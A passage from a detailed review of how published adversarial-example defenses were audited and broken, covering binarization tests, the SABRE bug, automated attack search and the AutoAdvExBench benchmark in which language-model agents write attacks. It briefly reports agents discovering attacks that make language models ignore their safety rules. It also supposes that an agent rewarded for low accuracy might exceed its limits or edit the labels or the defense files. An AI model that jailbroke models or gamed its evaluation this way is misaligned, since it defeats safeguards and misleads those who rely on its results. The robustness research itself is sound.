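1. Train a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner copies in class 0 and the boundary copies in class 1. It must classify all of them correctly, or the test skips this image.
2. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover about the same range as the original model's, since extreme logits can defeat an attack.
3. Run the authors' attack on the modified model, starting from the clean image. Every boundary copy is within the limit and in the other class, so the attack should succeed.
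4. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack used steps, to find out how easy the task is.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does substantially better than random search. The task's difficulty depends on how close the new layer's decision boundary lies to the planted examples. If the task is too easy, any attack passes, and if it is too hard, even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or if random search does nearly as well once it does.

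Detectors need two versions of the test, and a good attack should pass both. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject few inputs in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version plants examples that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find them.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses and flagged the original evaluations of eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of these. The other two had not been broken, so they were a better trial of the test:

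- A training method by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Freezing them and increasing PGD from 20 steps to 75 gave a perfect score on the test, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 1% or less.
- A detector by Yang and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 99%, from an attack that ignored the detector. The attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that also matched the features of a clean image scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

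The test missed flaws in the evaluations of EMPIR and Feature Scatter. EMPIR's attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it could correct the prediction for an image the model had already misclassified. This error has no effect in the test because the modified model classifies every clean image correctly. For Feature Scatter, the test's task was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. The simpler comparison between a single-step attack and AutoAttack had indicated a problem with this defense.

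Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test, though these failures aren't necessarily false alarms. One was an attack on the honeypot defense, and Zimmermann and colleagues think its imperfect score may mean that a better attack exists.

The test's detection rate of eleven out of thirteen is high, but it may be lower for new papers, because most of these evaluations were known to be flawed and the test had to be adapted to several of the defenses. The test may also be difficult or impossible to build for models without an ordinary last layer, such as generative classifiers.

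### Faulty code: SABRE

By 2024, authors and reviewers could use all of these checks. That year the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted SABRE, a filter that removes suspected adversarial noise from an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its developers, Diallo and Patras, reported that attacks succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

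*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found several warning signs in the defense's original paper. The defense appeared to keep about 93% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is impossible. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. PGD with 100 steps also did less damage than a single-step attack. To show how easy these problems were to notice, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and asked it to comment on particular passages. GPT-4 correctly described the first two problems.

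The evaluation failed because one line of code wrapped SABRE's filter in BPDA, which replaced the filter's gradient with that of the identity function. The filter was differentiable, so PGD could have used its exact gradient. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On handwritten digits, it fell to below 5% with seven PGD steps and to 0% with 100.

Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and changed the defense, which led to three more rounds:

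| Version of the code | Problem | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unnecessary BPDA hides a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| Second: rounds pixel values | The rounding function's slope has the wrong sign almost everywhere | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Third: rounds to eight levels | The gradient is zero, so accuracy appears to be 90% | Skip the rounding when computing the attack | 0% |
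| Fourth: no rounding | PGD raises accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The CIFAR-10 result for the second version comes from a model that Carlini trained himself, because the developers had not provided one. On handwritten digits, the second version rounded every pixel to black or white, and the attack succeeded on 21% of images. An earlier study had reported a 13% attack success rate against this rounding alone, so the rest of SABRE seemed to make the model weaker.

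In their reply, Diallo and Patras defended the higher accuracy under attack by saying that the filter becomes stronger when it detects more noise, and that ordinary inputs contain noise too. They agreed that adversarial examples must exist at 0.5 but said that no attack is guaranteed to find them. That is true, but in saying so they conceded that the published figure measured the attack's weakness. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed for SABRE to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model, but Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

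The defense's developers first told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of the defense and that they had accidentally left it out of the released code. They later told him that the version without rounding matched the original experiments. However, this version had 100% accuracy under their own PGD attack, while the paper had reported 93%. They did not check the adversarial examples that Carlini sent them for this version.

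### What passing every check does not prove

An evaluation can follow the guidelines and still overestimate robustness. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports five checks for gradient masking on a new defense. Accuracy was 76.81% after one PGD step and 44.83% after 40. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 70.13% or 67.30%, depending on the attack. Testing 100,000 random perturbations of each image that had withstood attack found no more adversarial examples. PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced accuracy to 0%, and raising the limit from 8/255 to 64/255 lowered it steadily to 8.12%. The paper concludes that the defense does not mask gradients, which may well be correct. But AutoAttack reduced the defense's accuracy to 39.43%, so the PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high.

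The formal tests have the same limitation. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. An attack passes the binarization test by finding an example planted by random sampling, but the original model may have adversarial examples that are much harder to find.

The course of an attack might also provide evidence of a failed evaluation. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2.

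The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, although their accuracy at a limit of 0.2 was 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss curve does not show how robust a model is. But the curves came from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the networks had 73.0% and 75.3% accuracy, so similar curves are to be expected.

Durgule compared the gradient's direction at the first step with its direction at the next, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, even though the second was slightly more robust at the limit tested. A change in the gradient's direction therefore does not prove gradient masking, at least in small networks like these.

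## Automating the adaptive attack

Carlini broke the honeypot defense in an afternoon, but this still required an expert to read the paper, guess what was wrong with its evaluation, and write a matching attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen audits that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated and always require careful and appropriate tuning". AutoAttack is automated, but it runs the same four attacks on every defense instead of adapting to each one. Later researchers tested Tramèr's claim more directly, first with programs that search through the parts of known attacks, and then with language models that write the attack themselves.

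### Searching through the parts of known attacks

Experts who break defenses reuse many of the same techniques. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, sorted the parts of published attacks into three groups and built a tool, A³, that tries out combinations of them on a given defense:

- Attack algorithms: A³ chooses among eight, including PGD, Auto-PGD, FAB and Square Attack, and sets details such as the number of steps and the use of EOT.
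- Changes to the network: it can delete a layer whose output has the same shape as its input, or apply BPDA. The BPDA stand-in is either the identity function or one of two small networks that learn to imitate the original component.
- Loss functions: the loss can be targeted or untargeted, and can use logits or probabilities. Some of the losses match the logits or features of a clean image from another class.

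A³ computes perturbations on the altered network but counts an attack as successful only if the image also fools the original defense.

There are too many combinations to try each one on a full test set. A³ first chooses the changes to the network by testing the options with Auto-PGD. It then runs 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, using a statistical model to propose new candidates based on how earlier ones performed. It runs the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, then keeps the best one. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas testing all 64 candidates on 10,000 images would take 640,000. A³ sets aside the images that the winning attack breaks and searches twice more on the rest, so the final attack is a sequence of three.

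Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 models, adding BPDA to AutoAttack where a model needed it. On ten models, A³ lowered accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Limit | AutoAttack | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-Winners Take All | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56%; 17.70% with more time |
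| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54%; 26.87% with eight attacks |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 4/255 | 44.78% | 44.69% |
| A leading RobustBench model | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |

The two tools differed by at most 0.1 points on five adversarially trained models from the top of RobustBench. These models have no unusual component to remove or approximate, and every attack A³ found for them was a variant of Auto-PGD.

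The count of ten is a little high. Three of the ten combine an existing model with an added component, such as random rotation. A fourth, the adversarially trained k-Winners model, qualifies only because Yao and colleagues raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image, which increased the attack's running time from less than two hours to 38.

The parts also came from attacks that had already broken some of these defenses, so A³ had the benefit of hindsight. Yao and colleagues addressed this by comparing it with three handmade attacks that were not in its search space:

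- Stutz and colleagues had reduced their own detector's accuracy to 36.9% with a custom attack, and to 31.6% by adding black-box attacks. A³ did worse with a sequence of three attacks but better with eight.
- For adversarially trained k-Winners Take All at 8/255, Yao and colleagues removed NES, the averaging method that had reduced accuracy to 0.16%. A³ found another attack that reduced it to 2.31%.
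- Against *Turning a weakness into a strength*, which the auditors had reduced to 0%, A³ reached 3.07%. It used a fairly weak form of PGD that evaded the detector because it didn't make the model overconfident.

Any one of these results would have shown that the defense had failed. The 2020 claim was therefore too strong, because a program can do much of the tuning. In another example, a 50-step attack on thermometer encoding left 18.5% accuracy with the identity function as the BPDA stand-in and 3.7% with a small two-layer network. An automated search can try both stand-ins, as an expert might.

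An automated search can only use the components people have given it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave new kinds of attack to human experts. The later attack on DUCAT, for instance, needed a loss that treats each class and its dummy as a pair, which a search over standard losses would not contain. Computing time is another limit, since A³ with its normal settings needed between 40 minutes and 17 hours of search per model on one graphics processor.

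### Choosing an ensemble automatically

AutoAE, the program Liu and colleagues used to build their attack ensembles, searches a much smaller space. It selects only which of 11 standard attacks to run and for how many steps, without changing the network or the losses. It ranks attacks by how many additional images they break per step, so one that breaks 10 more images in 50 steps ranks above one that breaks 15 more in 100. Liu and colleagues prove that the finished ensemble breaks at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble of the same attacks could break in the same number of steps. The proof applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble.

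The gains over AutoAttack were small. They were below half a percentage point on all twenty CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit. The largest gain among all 45 models was 3.3 points, on a model with an ℓ2 limit.

Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the leaderboard's top model and report that it reduced accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. The 46.3% figure is doubtful because the special ensemble draws on the same attacks and has only 664 steps in total.

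### AutoAdvExBench

A language model can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of attack components. In 2023, Carlini directed GPT-4 as it wrote the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a published defense. He and coauthors later cited his paper on the attack, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, as one of several showing that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective.

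In AutoAdvExBench, their 2025 benchmark, a language model has to do the whole job as an agent, running code and deciding its own next step. Two of its five developers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also written the 2020 study. They wanted a large and varied set of real defenses, so they started from nearly every paper posted to a preprint server in ten years:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Start | 612,495 |
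| A simple text classifier selects papers on adversarial machine learning | About 10,000 |
| GPT-4o selects possible defenses | 1,652 |
| The researchers keep clear and distinct defenses with public code | 211 |
| The researchers get the code to run | 46 |

The code for most of the 211 papers still didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. The remaining 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, because some propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one implementation. The researchers included only a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others.

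They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness, which brought the total to 75. These exercises are also published defenses, but rewritten for the course to be as short and easy to analyze as possible.

For each defense, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a correct implementation that classifies images, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images. It must return perturbed versions of the images and may use any method and any amount of computation. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 for handwritten digits. Access to the paper didn't help the agents and sometimes made them do worse.

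Carlini and his coauthors prefer to report each defense's accuracy under attack. When they need a single number, they count a defense as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy. For a defense with 90% clean accuracy, the threshold is 45%.

The models they first tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from Anthropic), broke nothing when asked to write an attack directly, even with eight attempts. When the models could run their code and correct errors 30 times, they broke at most three defenses each. The researchers then gave the agents tools and divided the work into four steps, each of which builds on the one before. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each agent completed at each step:

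| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images with the defense | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Compute useful gradients | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Run a single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Whether an agent has completed an intermediate step is partly a matter of judgment. The attacks were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

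### Why research code was harder

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the research implementations. (The first version of the paper inconsistently reports the latter result as 6 of 51 in the text and 9 of 51 in a caption.) Since the exercises are also published defenses, most of the difference in success rates probably comes from differences in their code.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on research code, failed at the first step on 20 of the 51 implementations. Many of these 20 alter the image with complicated code that the agent couldn't make differentiable. For some randomized defenses, the agent produced a correct version but didn't recognize that it was correct, because its outputs never exactly matched those of the original.

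Old software also hindered the agents, none of which broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 defenses, which is 21% of the full set, or 31% if these 16 are excluded.

But some failures were in the attack itself. When a defense masked its gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run PGD but never found the right way around the masking. In one case, it gave a component that had no gradient a made-up one that was useless for finding adversarial examples.

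The agents' results can be compared with those of human auditors for a few defenses. The models and settings differ, so only large differences mean much:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Best agent | Human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| SABRE | 99.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 49.1% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Under 5% |
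| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

An agent's failure to break a defense was therefore almost no evidence that the defense was robust. The first two results are more impressive, since k-Winners Take All had also been hard to break with ordinary PGD.

### From 13% to 37%

The version of the paper presented at ICML in July 2025 reports that an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations. The rise from 13% to 37% compares a single agent with an ensemble, because the 13% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone. The ICML version still lists that figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best single agent that version names, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%.

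In the first version, 14 of the 51 research implementations (27%) and 20 of the 24 exercises (83%) were broken by at least one agent. If the later ensemble result also counts a defense as broken when any agent succeeds, the two are roughly comparable, and the success rate on research code rose from 27% to 37%.

Scores on the exercises predicted performance on research code poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and Opus 4 broke 79%, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did better on research code.

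A brief search in October 2026 found no later scores on the benchmark and no agent-run audit of published image defenses, though work on automated testing continues, as in *Auto-ART* (2026). All the scores above come from models available by mid-2025, so 37% may not be the limit for current agents.

### Measuring a break automatically

A program can measure whether an attack has lowered a defense's accuracy, so an agent can test an attack, see the result and try again without human help. In *Claudini* (2026), agents used the same kind of feedback to revise attack algorithms repeatedly, and found some that beat more than 30 existing methods of making language models ignore their instructions or safety rules. This is some evidence against Yao and colleagues' 2021 view that automated methods could not find truly new attacks, although the targets were not image defenses.

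AutoAdvExBench's threshold can miss overstated robustness claims that an auditor would want to find. Suppose a defense with 88% clean accuracy is reported to have 60% robust accuracy, and an agent reduces that to 46%. The reported figure was at least 14 points too high, but the benchmark counts the defense as unbroken.

Some models may be impossible to break by this standard. The benchmark includes a model trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training, that has 85.9% clean accuracy. An agent would have to reduce its accuracy below 43%, but AutoAE reduced the accuracy of a similar model from the same developers only to 56.1%. A perfect agent would therefore probably score well below 100%.

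An agent can also meet the threshold without breaking the defense that the paper describes. Carlini and his coauthors warn that they may have implemented defenses with poor settings or in simplified versions. Their copy of the honeypot defense, for instance, classifies only 37.7% of clean images correctly. No agent broke it, but a successful attack on such a copy would be weak evidence that the original is broken. Black-box attacks can also break many defenses. Those breaks are real, but they don't show that the agent can analyze a defense, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

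The agent may also have seen a published attack in its training data. Carlini and his coauthors tested whether this would help by giving agents the paper that had broken a defense, and the success rate did not improve significantly. They concluded that the models could not yet make much use of the paper, though later models may be able to.

An agent rewarded only for low measured accuracy might also exceed the perturbation limit, or change the labels or the defense if it can edit those files. It might do some of this by accident. The first audit of *Ensemble everything everywhere* exceeded its perturbation limit because of a bug, and an agent that rewrites a defense to obtain gradients could attack a faulty copy.

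A separate program that the attacking agent can't edit should compare each image with the original and run it through the unmodified defense. For a randomized defense, the program should also use new random draws, so that the agent can't keep only the images that succeeded by luck. Someone still has to read the attack to learn why the defense failed. Carlini and his coauthors have published their agents' logs for this purpose on a website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*.

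## How far the audits lowered reported robustness

Croce and Hein's study gives the broadest measure of how much papers overstated the robustness of image classifiers. They ran the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model and listed the published accuracy beside their own result. Subtracting their result from the published figure gives the overstatement that AutoAttack could detect. The averages, counts and rankings below are calculated from their tables and do not appear in the study.

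### The spread of the reductions

The 49 models without random components lost a median of 3.9 percentage points and an average of 10.6. The average is much higher because a minority of the models lost far more than the rest.

| Fall from the published accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 1 point (including one tiny rise) | 5 |
| 1 to 3 points | 15 |
| 3 to 5 points | 8 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 20 points | 2 |
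| 20 to 30 points | 3 |
| 30 to 40 points | 7 |
| 64 points | 1 |

Thirty-six models lost less than 10 points each, with an average of 3.2. The other thirteen lost between 11.5 and 64.3 points and account for 77% of all the points lost. Only two models lost between 7 and 15 points, so almost none were close to the overall average of 10.6.

A careful evaluation can still be followed by a small fall, because AutoAttack did not exist when most of these papers came out. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. If every model had lost about as much, the published figures would all have been slightly too high, but the models' ranking would have been roughly right.

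A fall measured in percentage points can look small even when a model lost much of the robustness it claimed. One paper's CIFAR-100 model lost 9.2 of its 28.1 points, a third of its reported robustness, while the same paper's CIFAR-10 model lost 4.6 of 58, or 8%. Another defense claimed only 15.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost nearly all of it, yet its fall in percentage points ranks near the bottom of the thirteen large ones.

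These 49 models came from 32 papers, 10 of which had at least one model that lost more than 10 points. Including the three papers on randomized defenses brings the count to 12 of 35. The randomized models lost much more, with a median drop of 22.6 points over nine settings, but six of those settings come from a single paper.

All of these falls are minimums, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too, as it did with k-Winners Take All.

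### Re-ranking the CIFAR-10 models

Researchers use robustness figures mainly to compare defenses, so it matters whether the inflation changed their ranking. Croce and Hein tested 25 models on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues is a natural baseline, since any newer defense should beat it. Sixteen models had reported more than its 47.04%. The table ranks these sixteen and the baseline twice, by published accuracy and by accuracy under AutoAttack.

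| Method | Reported | AutoAttack | Rank by reported accuracy | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 14 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model A | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 17 |
| Extra unlabelled data, method A | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 13 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model B | 58.6% | 29.35% | 5 | 16 |
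| Model from a study of overfitting | 58% | 53.42% | 6 | 4 |
| Pre-training | 57.4% | 54.92% | 7 | 3 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 34.22% | 8 | 15 |
| Extra unlabelled data, method B | 56.30% | 56.03% | 9 | 2 |
| Rethinking cross-entropy, with adversarial training | 55.0% | 43.48% | 10 | 11 |
| Model from a public software library | 53.29% | 49.25% | 11 | 6 |
| Training that targets hidden layers | 53.04% | 49.12% | 12 | 7 |
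| Local linearization | 52.81% | 52.84% | 13 | 5 |
| Metric learning | 50.03% | 47.41% | 14 | 8 |
| Faster adversarial training | 47.98% | 44.83% | 15 | 9 |
| Margin maximization | 47.18% | 41.44% | 16 | 12 |
| Baseline (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

Under AutoAttack, seven of the sixteen defenses fall below the baseline's 44.04%, including four of the five with the highest published scores.

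Among the sixteen, the published order barely predicts the order under AutoAttack. The rank correlation is −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. With so few models, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Low published figures were more informative. Eight other models had published figures below the baseline, and all eight stayed below it under AutoAttack.

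Scoring below the baseline doesn't always mean that a method is worse. The adversarially trained version of rethinking cross-entropy fell only 0.6 points short, with a smaller network than the baseline's. The margin-maximization model also uses a smaller network. The other five use wide networks much like the baseline's and scored 7 to 17 points below it.

These five also had the highest clean accuracy of the sixteen, between 90% and 93%, and the five largest falls in reported robustness. Their papers had reported unusually high accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so defenses that seemed to avoid most of that loss should have been tested with especially strong attacks.

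Croce and Hein's results also point to the choice of attack objective as the common cause of most of the inflation. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, all seven models that fell below the baseline scored within 4 points of their published figures. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which aims at each wrong class in turn, gave accuracies 8 to 40 points lower than cross-entropy did. For the nine models that stayed above the baseline, the two attacks never differed by more than 4 points. A better-tuned search with cross-entropy would therefore have revealed little of the inflation.

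The error was not easy to notice, since the older Carlini-Wagner loss, used without a target class, still left six of the seven models with robust accuracy above 50%. However, multi-targeted attacks had already been published by 2019, and comparing one with ordinary PGD would probably have revealed the error in most of these models before publication.

### Why the highest scores were the least reliable

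A published score $R$ is the sum of a defense's true robust accuracy $T$ and the error $E$ in its evaluation:

$$R_i=T_i+E_i$$

The error $E$ in reported robustness is nearly always positive, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness $T$. (Testing on a sample of images can produce small negative errors.) A paper can therefore reach the top of a ranking with a high $T$ or a high $E$.

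Suppose that twenty papers each propose a defense. Sixteen of the defenses have true accuracies between 40% and 58%, and their papers overstate these by 3 points, so none of them reports more than 61%. The other four defenses have a true accuracy of 30%, but their papers report 65% because they tested against weak attacks. These four badly wrong evaluations are only a fifth of the total, but they take the top four places.

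The sixteen CIFAR-10 models show the same effect. Under AutoAttack, the best of them beat the baseline by 15.5 points, a gain that took new methods and extra data. A poor choice of attack could raise a model's reported score by as much as 40 points without making the model more robust. The five models with the highest published scores lost an average of 25.7 points, compared with 5.6 for the other eleven.

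Part of this pattern is automatic, since a model that ranks high only because of a bad evaluation must lose a lot when someone evaluates it properly. A reader who picks the highest published score is therefore also selecting for evaluation errors, even if every paper was written in good faith. For the same reason, the pattern is not evidence that ambitious researchers test their work less carefully.

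A researcher who chose the model with the highest published score would have got one 7.6 points worse than the baseline. Inflated scores can also hide real progress. A new defense with a true accuracy of 60% would have been better than every model in the table but ranked only fifth by published figures.

The same selection can happen before publication. A researcher who tests several versions of a defense with the same weak attack and publishes the best result may be selecting the version whose robustness the attack overestimates most. Li and colleagues found a small-scale case of this in TRADES, where saving the model with the best score against PGD could favour one with masked gradients.

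Peer review removed some, but not most, of the inflated claims. Croce and Hein mark two of the sixteen models as coming from rejected conference submissions. Both fell below the baseline, including Adversarial Interpolation, which had the highest published score of all. Leading conferences had accepted the papers behind the other five models that fell below the baseline, and the two rejections may have had nothing to do with robustness.

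### A black-box audit of nine defenses

The nine defenses in *Beware the Black-Box* faced a weaker attacker, who can't see the model's weights. This attacker sends the training images to the defended model, trains a substitute on its answers, and transfers adversarial examples from the substitute. The study measures how much better a defense does than no defense at all:

$$A_i=D_i-V$$

Here $D_i$ is the accuracy of defense $i$ on the attacker's images, and $V$ is the accuracy of an undefended model under the same kind of attack. If the undefended model gets 10% right and the defended one gets 30%, the gain is 20 points. The researchers treat a gain of less than 25 points as marginal. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and a defense can't gain much when the attack fails against the undefended model.

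Seven of the nine defenses stayed below 25 points on CIFAR-10, and seven did so on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. The two exceptions were not the same on both:

- Buffer zones passed on both datasets. It shows the image to several classifiers, each through a different secret transformation, and rejects the image unless they all agree. Its largest version gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under one attack, but lost 17 points of clean accuracy.
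- The Odds are Odd gained up to 31.9 points on CIFAR-10. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, the gain was 19.3 points there and only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.
- A defense that applies a random series of image transformations passed on Fashion-MNIST. One version of it lost 15 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the version with the most transformations usually did worse than no defense.

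Four of the nine were also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke with hand-designed attacks. Three of these (k-Winners Take All, ensemble diversity and error-correcting codes) did no better than an undefended model in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, although the attacker knew much less. The fourth, The Odds are Odd, showed a larger gain, but this is weak evidence of robustness because an attacker who knew how its detector worked could evade it completely.

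A small gain over an undefended model suggests that a defense does little, but it can't show by how many points the paper overstated the defense's robustness.

### What the audits have in common

The table sets this study beside the main audits of image classifiers.

| Audit | Sample | How the auditors chose it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 defenses | Detectors, from seven papers | Evaded all ten |
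| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defenses | ICLR papers claiming white-box robustness without a proof | Broke six completely and one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defenses | Accepted at three leading conferences, each illustrating an idea | Circumvented all; most were no better than a baseline model |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 models without random components | A model or code was available | Lowered 48; 13 by more than 10 points |
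| *Beware the Black-Box*, 2020 | 9 defenses | Different combinations of methods, mostly from leading conferences | Seven gained under 25 points on each dataset |
| Pintor and colleagues, 2021 | 7 defenses | Mostly known to have flawed evaluations | Reduced all to below 10% accuracy |
| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 9 defenses | Defenses that adapt to each input | None of the five with robust base models improved on them |

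None of these audits found that a large group of defenses was as robust as reported. But they don't show what share of all published defenses would fail, and adding up their counts would only introduce more error, because the audits measure different outcomes and some defenses appear in several of them. For instance, all three audits from 2020 include K-Winners Take All and ensemble diversity.

The failure rate also depends on how auditors chose their samples. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses for variety and left out plain adversarial training, so their sample doesn't reflect how common each kind of defense is. Eight of their thirteen defenses have accuracy figures from both before and after the audit, and all eight lost at least 12 points. In Croce and Hein's sample, which includes many variants of adversarial training, only 13 of 49 models lost more than 10 points.

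The two studies' findings are consistent. Both studies tested four of the same defenses, and at least one version of each defense also lost more than 20 points under AutoAttack. The failure rates therefore differ largely because of which other defenses each study included.

Croce and Hein's sample has a different gap, since it leaves out defenses whose authors shared neither weights nor code. The true failure rate is higher than the sample's if authors with weak evaluations were less likely to share, but the omission may not matter much if the missing models were simply lost. Nobody can tell which happened from the results alone. The gap can be large even when authors share their code, because AutoAdvExBench's developers could not get most of the shared code to run.

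Athalye and colleagues' audit comes closest to a base rate, because they chose papers by conference and type of claim. But nine papers from one year are too few to represent the field, especially since evaluation methods changed soon afterward. Most of the audited defenses date from 2020 or earlier, and later authors could run AutoAttack before publishing, so typical errors may now be smaller. The failures of SABRE and the dummy-class defense show that large errors still occur, but two cases can't establish how often.

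### Defenses for graph neural networks

An audit outside image classification, of defenses for graph neural networks, found similar problems. A graph neural network classifies each point in a network using its links to other points. In a citation network, for example, it can predict a paper's subject from the features of that paper and of the papers it is linked to. An attacker adds or deletes links instead of changing pixels, either before or after the model is trained.

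In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defenses into categories and audited seven of them (14%), usually the most cited in a category. They chose the seven before running any experiment and reported the results for all of them, so they could not have selected the failures. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they left out robust training methods. Almost none of the 49 defenses had been tested with an adaptive attack in its original paper. The usual test was to transfer an attack computed on an undefended network.

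To compare defenses without fixing a single limit on the attacker, the auditors plotted accuracy $c(b)$ against the number of links $b$ that the attacker may change. For attacks on the whole test set, they measured the area between this curve and the accuracy $a$ of a simpler network that ignores the links:

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a\big)\,db$$

The two accuracies are equal at $b_0$, and beyond $b_0$ the defender would get higher accuracy by ignoring the links. For attacks on single points, the auditors used the whole area under the curve.

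Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average. This fall is relative, so an area of 0.20 would shrink to 0.12, and it can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the image audits. The starting figures come from the auditors' own transferred attacks, not the original papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues expect their transferred attacks on whole test sets to be slightly stronger than the usual ones, so the 40% may understate how inflated the reported robustness was.

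Almost half of the seven defenses did worse than an undefended network under attacks on the whole test set, and most of the others made little difference. Two kept some of their gains in some cases. One trains on randomly altered data, and the other replaces the average over a point's neighbours with a version of the median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The auditors had adjusted each defense's settings to make it more robust without changing its clean accuracy, so poor settings probably do not explain the failures.

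The worst failure was SVD-GCN, a filter that keeps only the main patterns in the table of links. Its accuracy on one citation network fell to 9% when the attacker could change 5% of the links after training. The filter's gradients were too unstable to use, so the auditors replaced it with weights that estimate how much of each changed link would get through. Their first working attack took about three days, compared with half an hour for another defense, which removes links between dissimilar points.

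The auditors published their perturbed graphs as a minimum test for new defenses, much as Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack. The auditors warn that their test can't replace an adaptive attack. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if they had removed the graphs made for that defense.

### Language models and privacy

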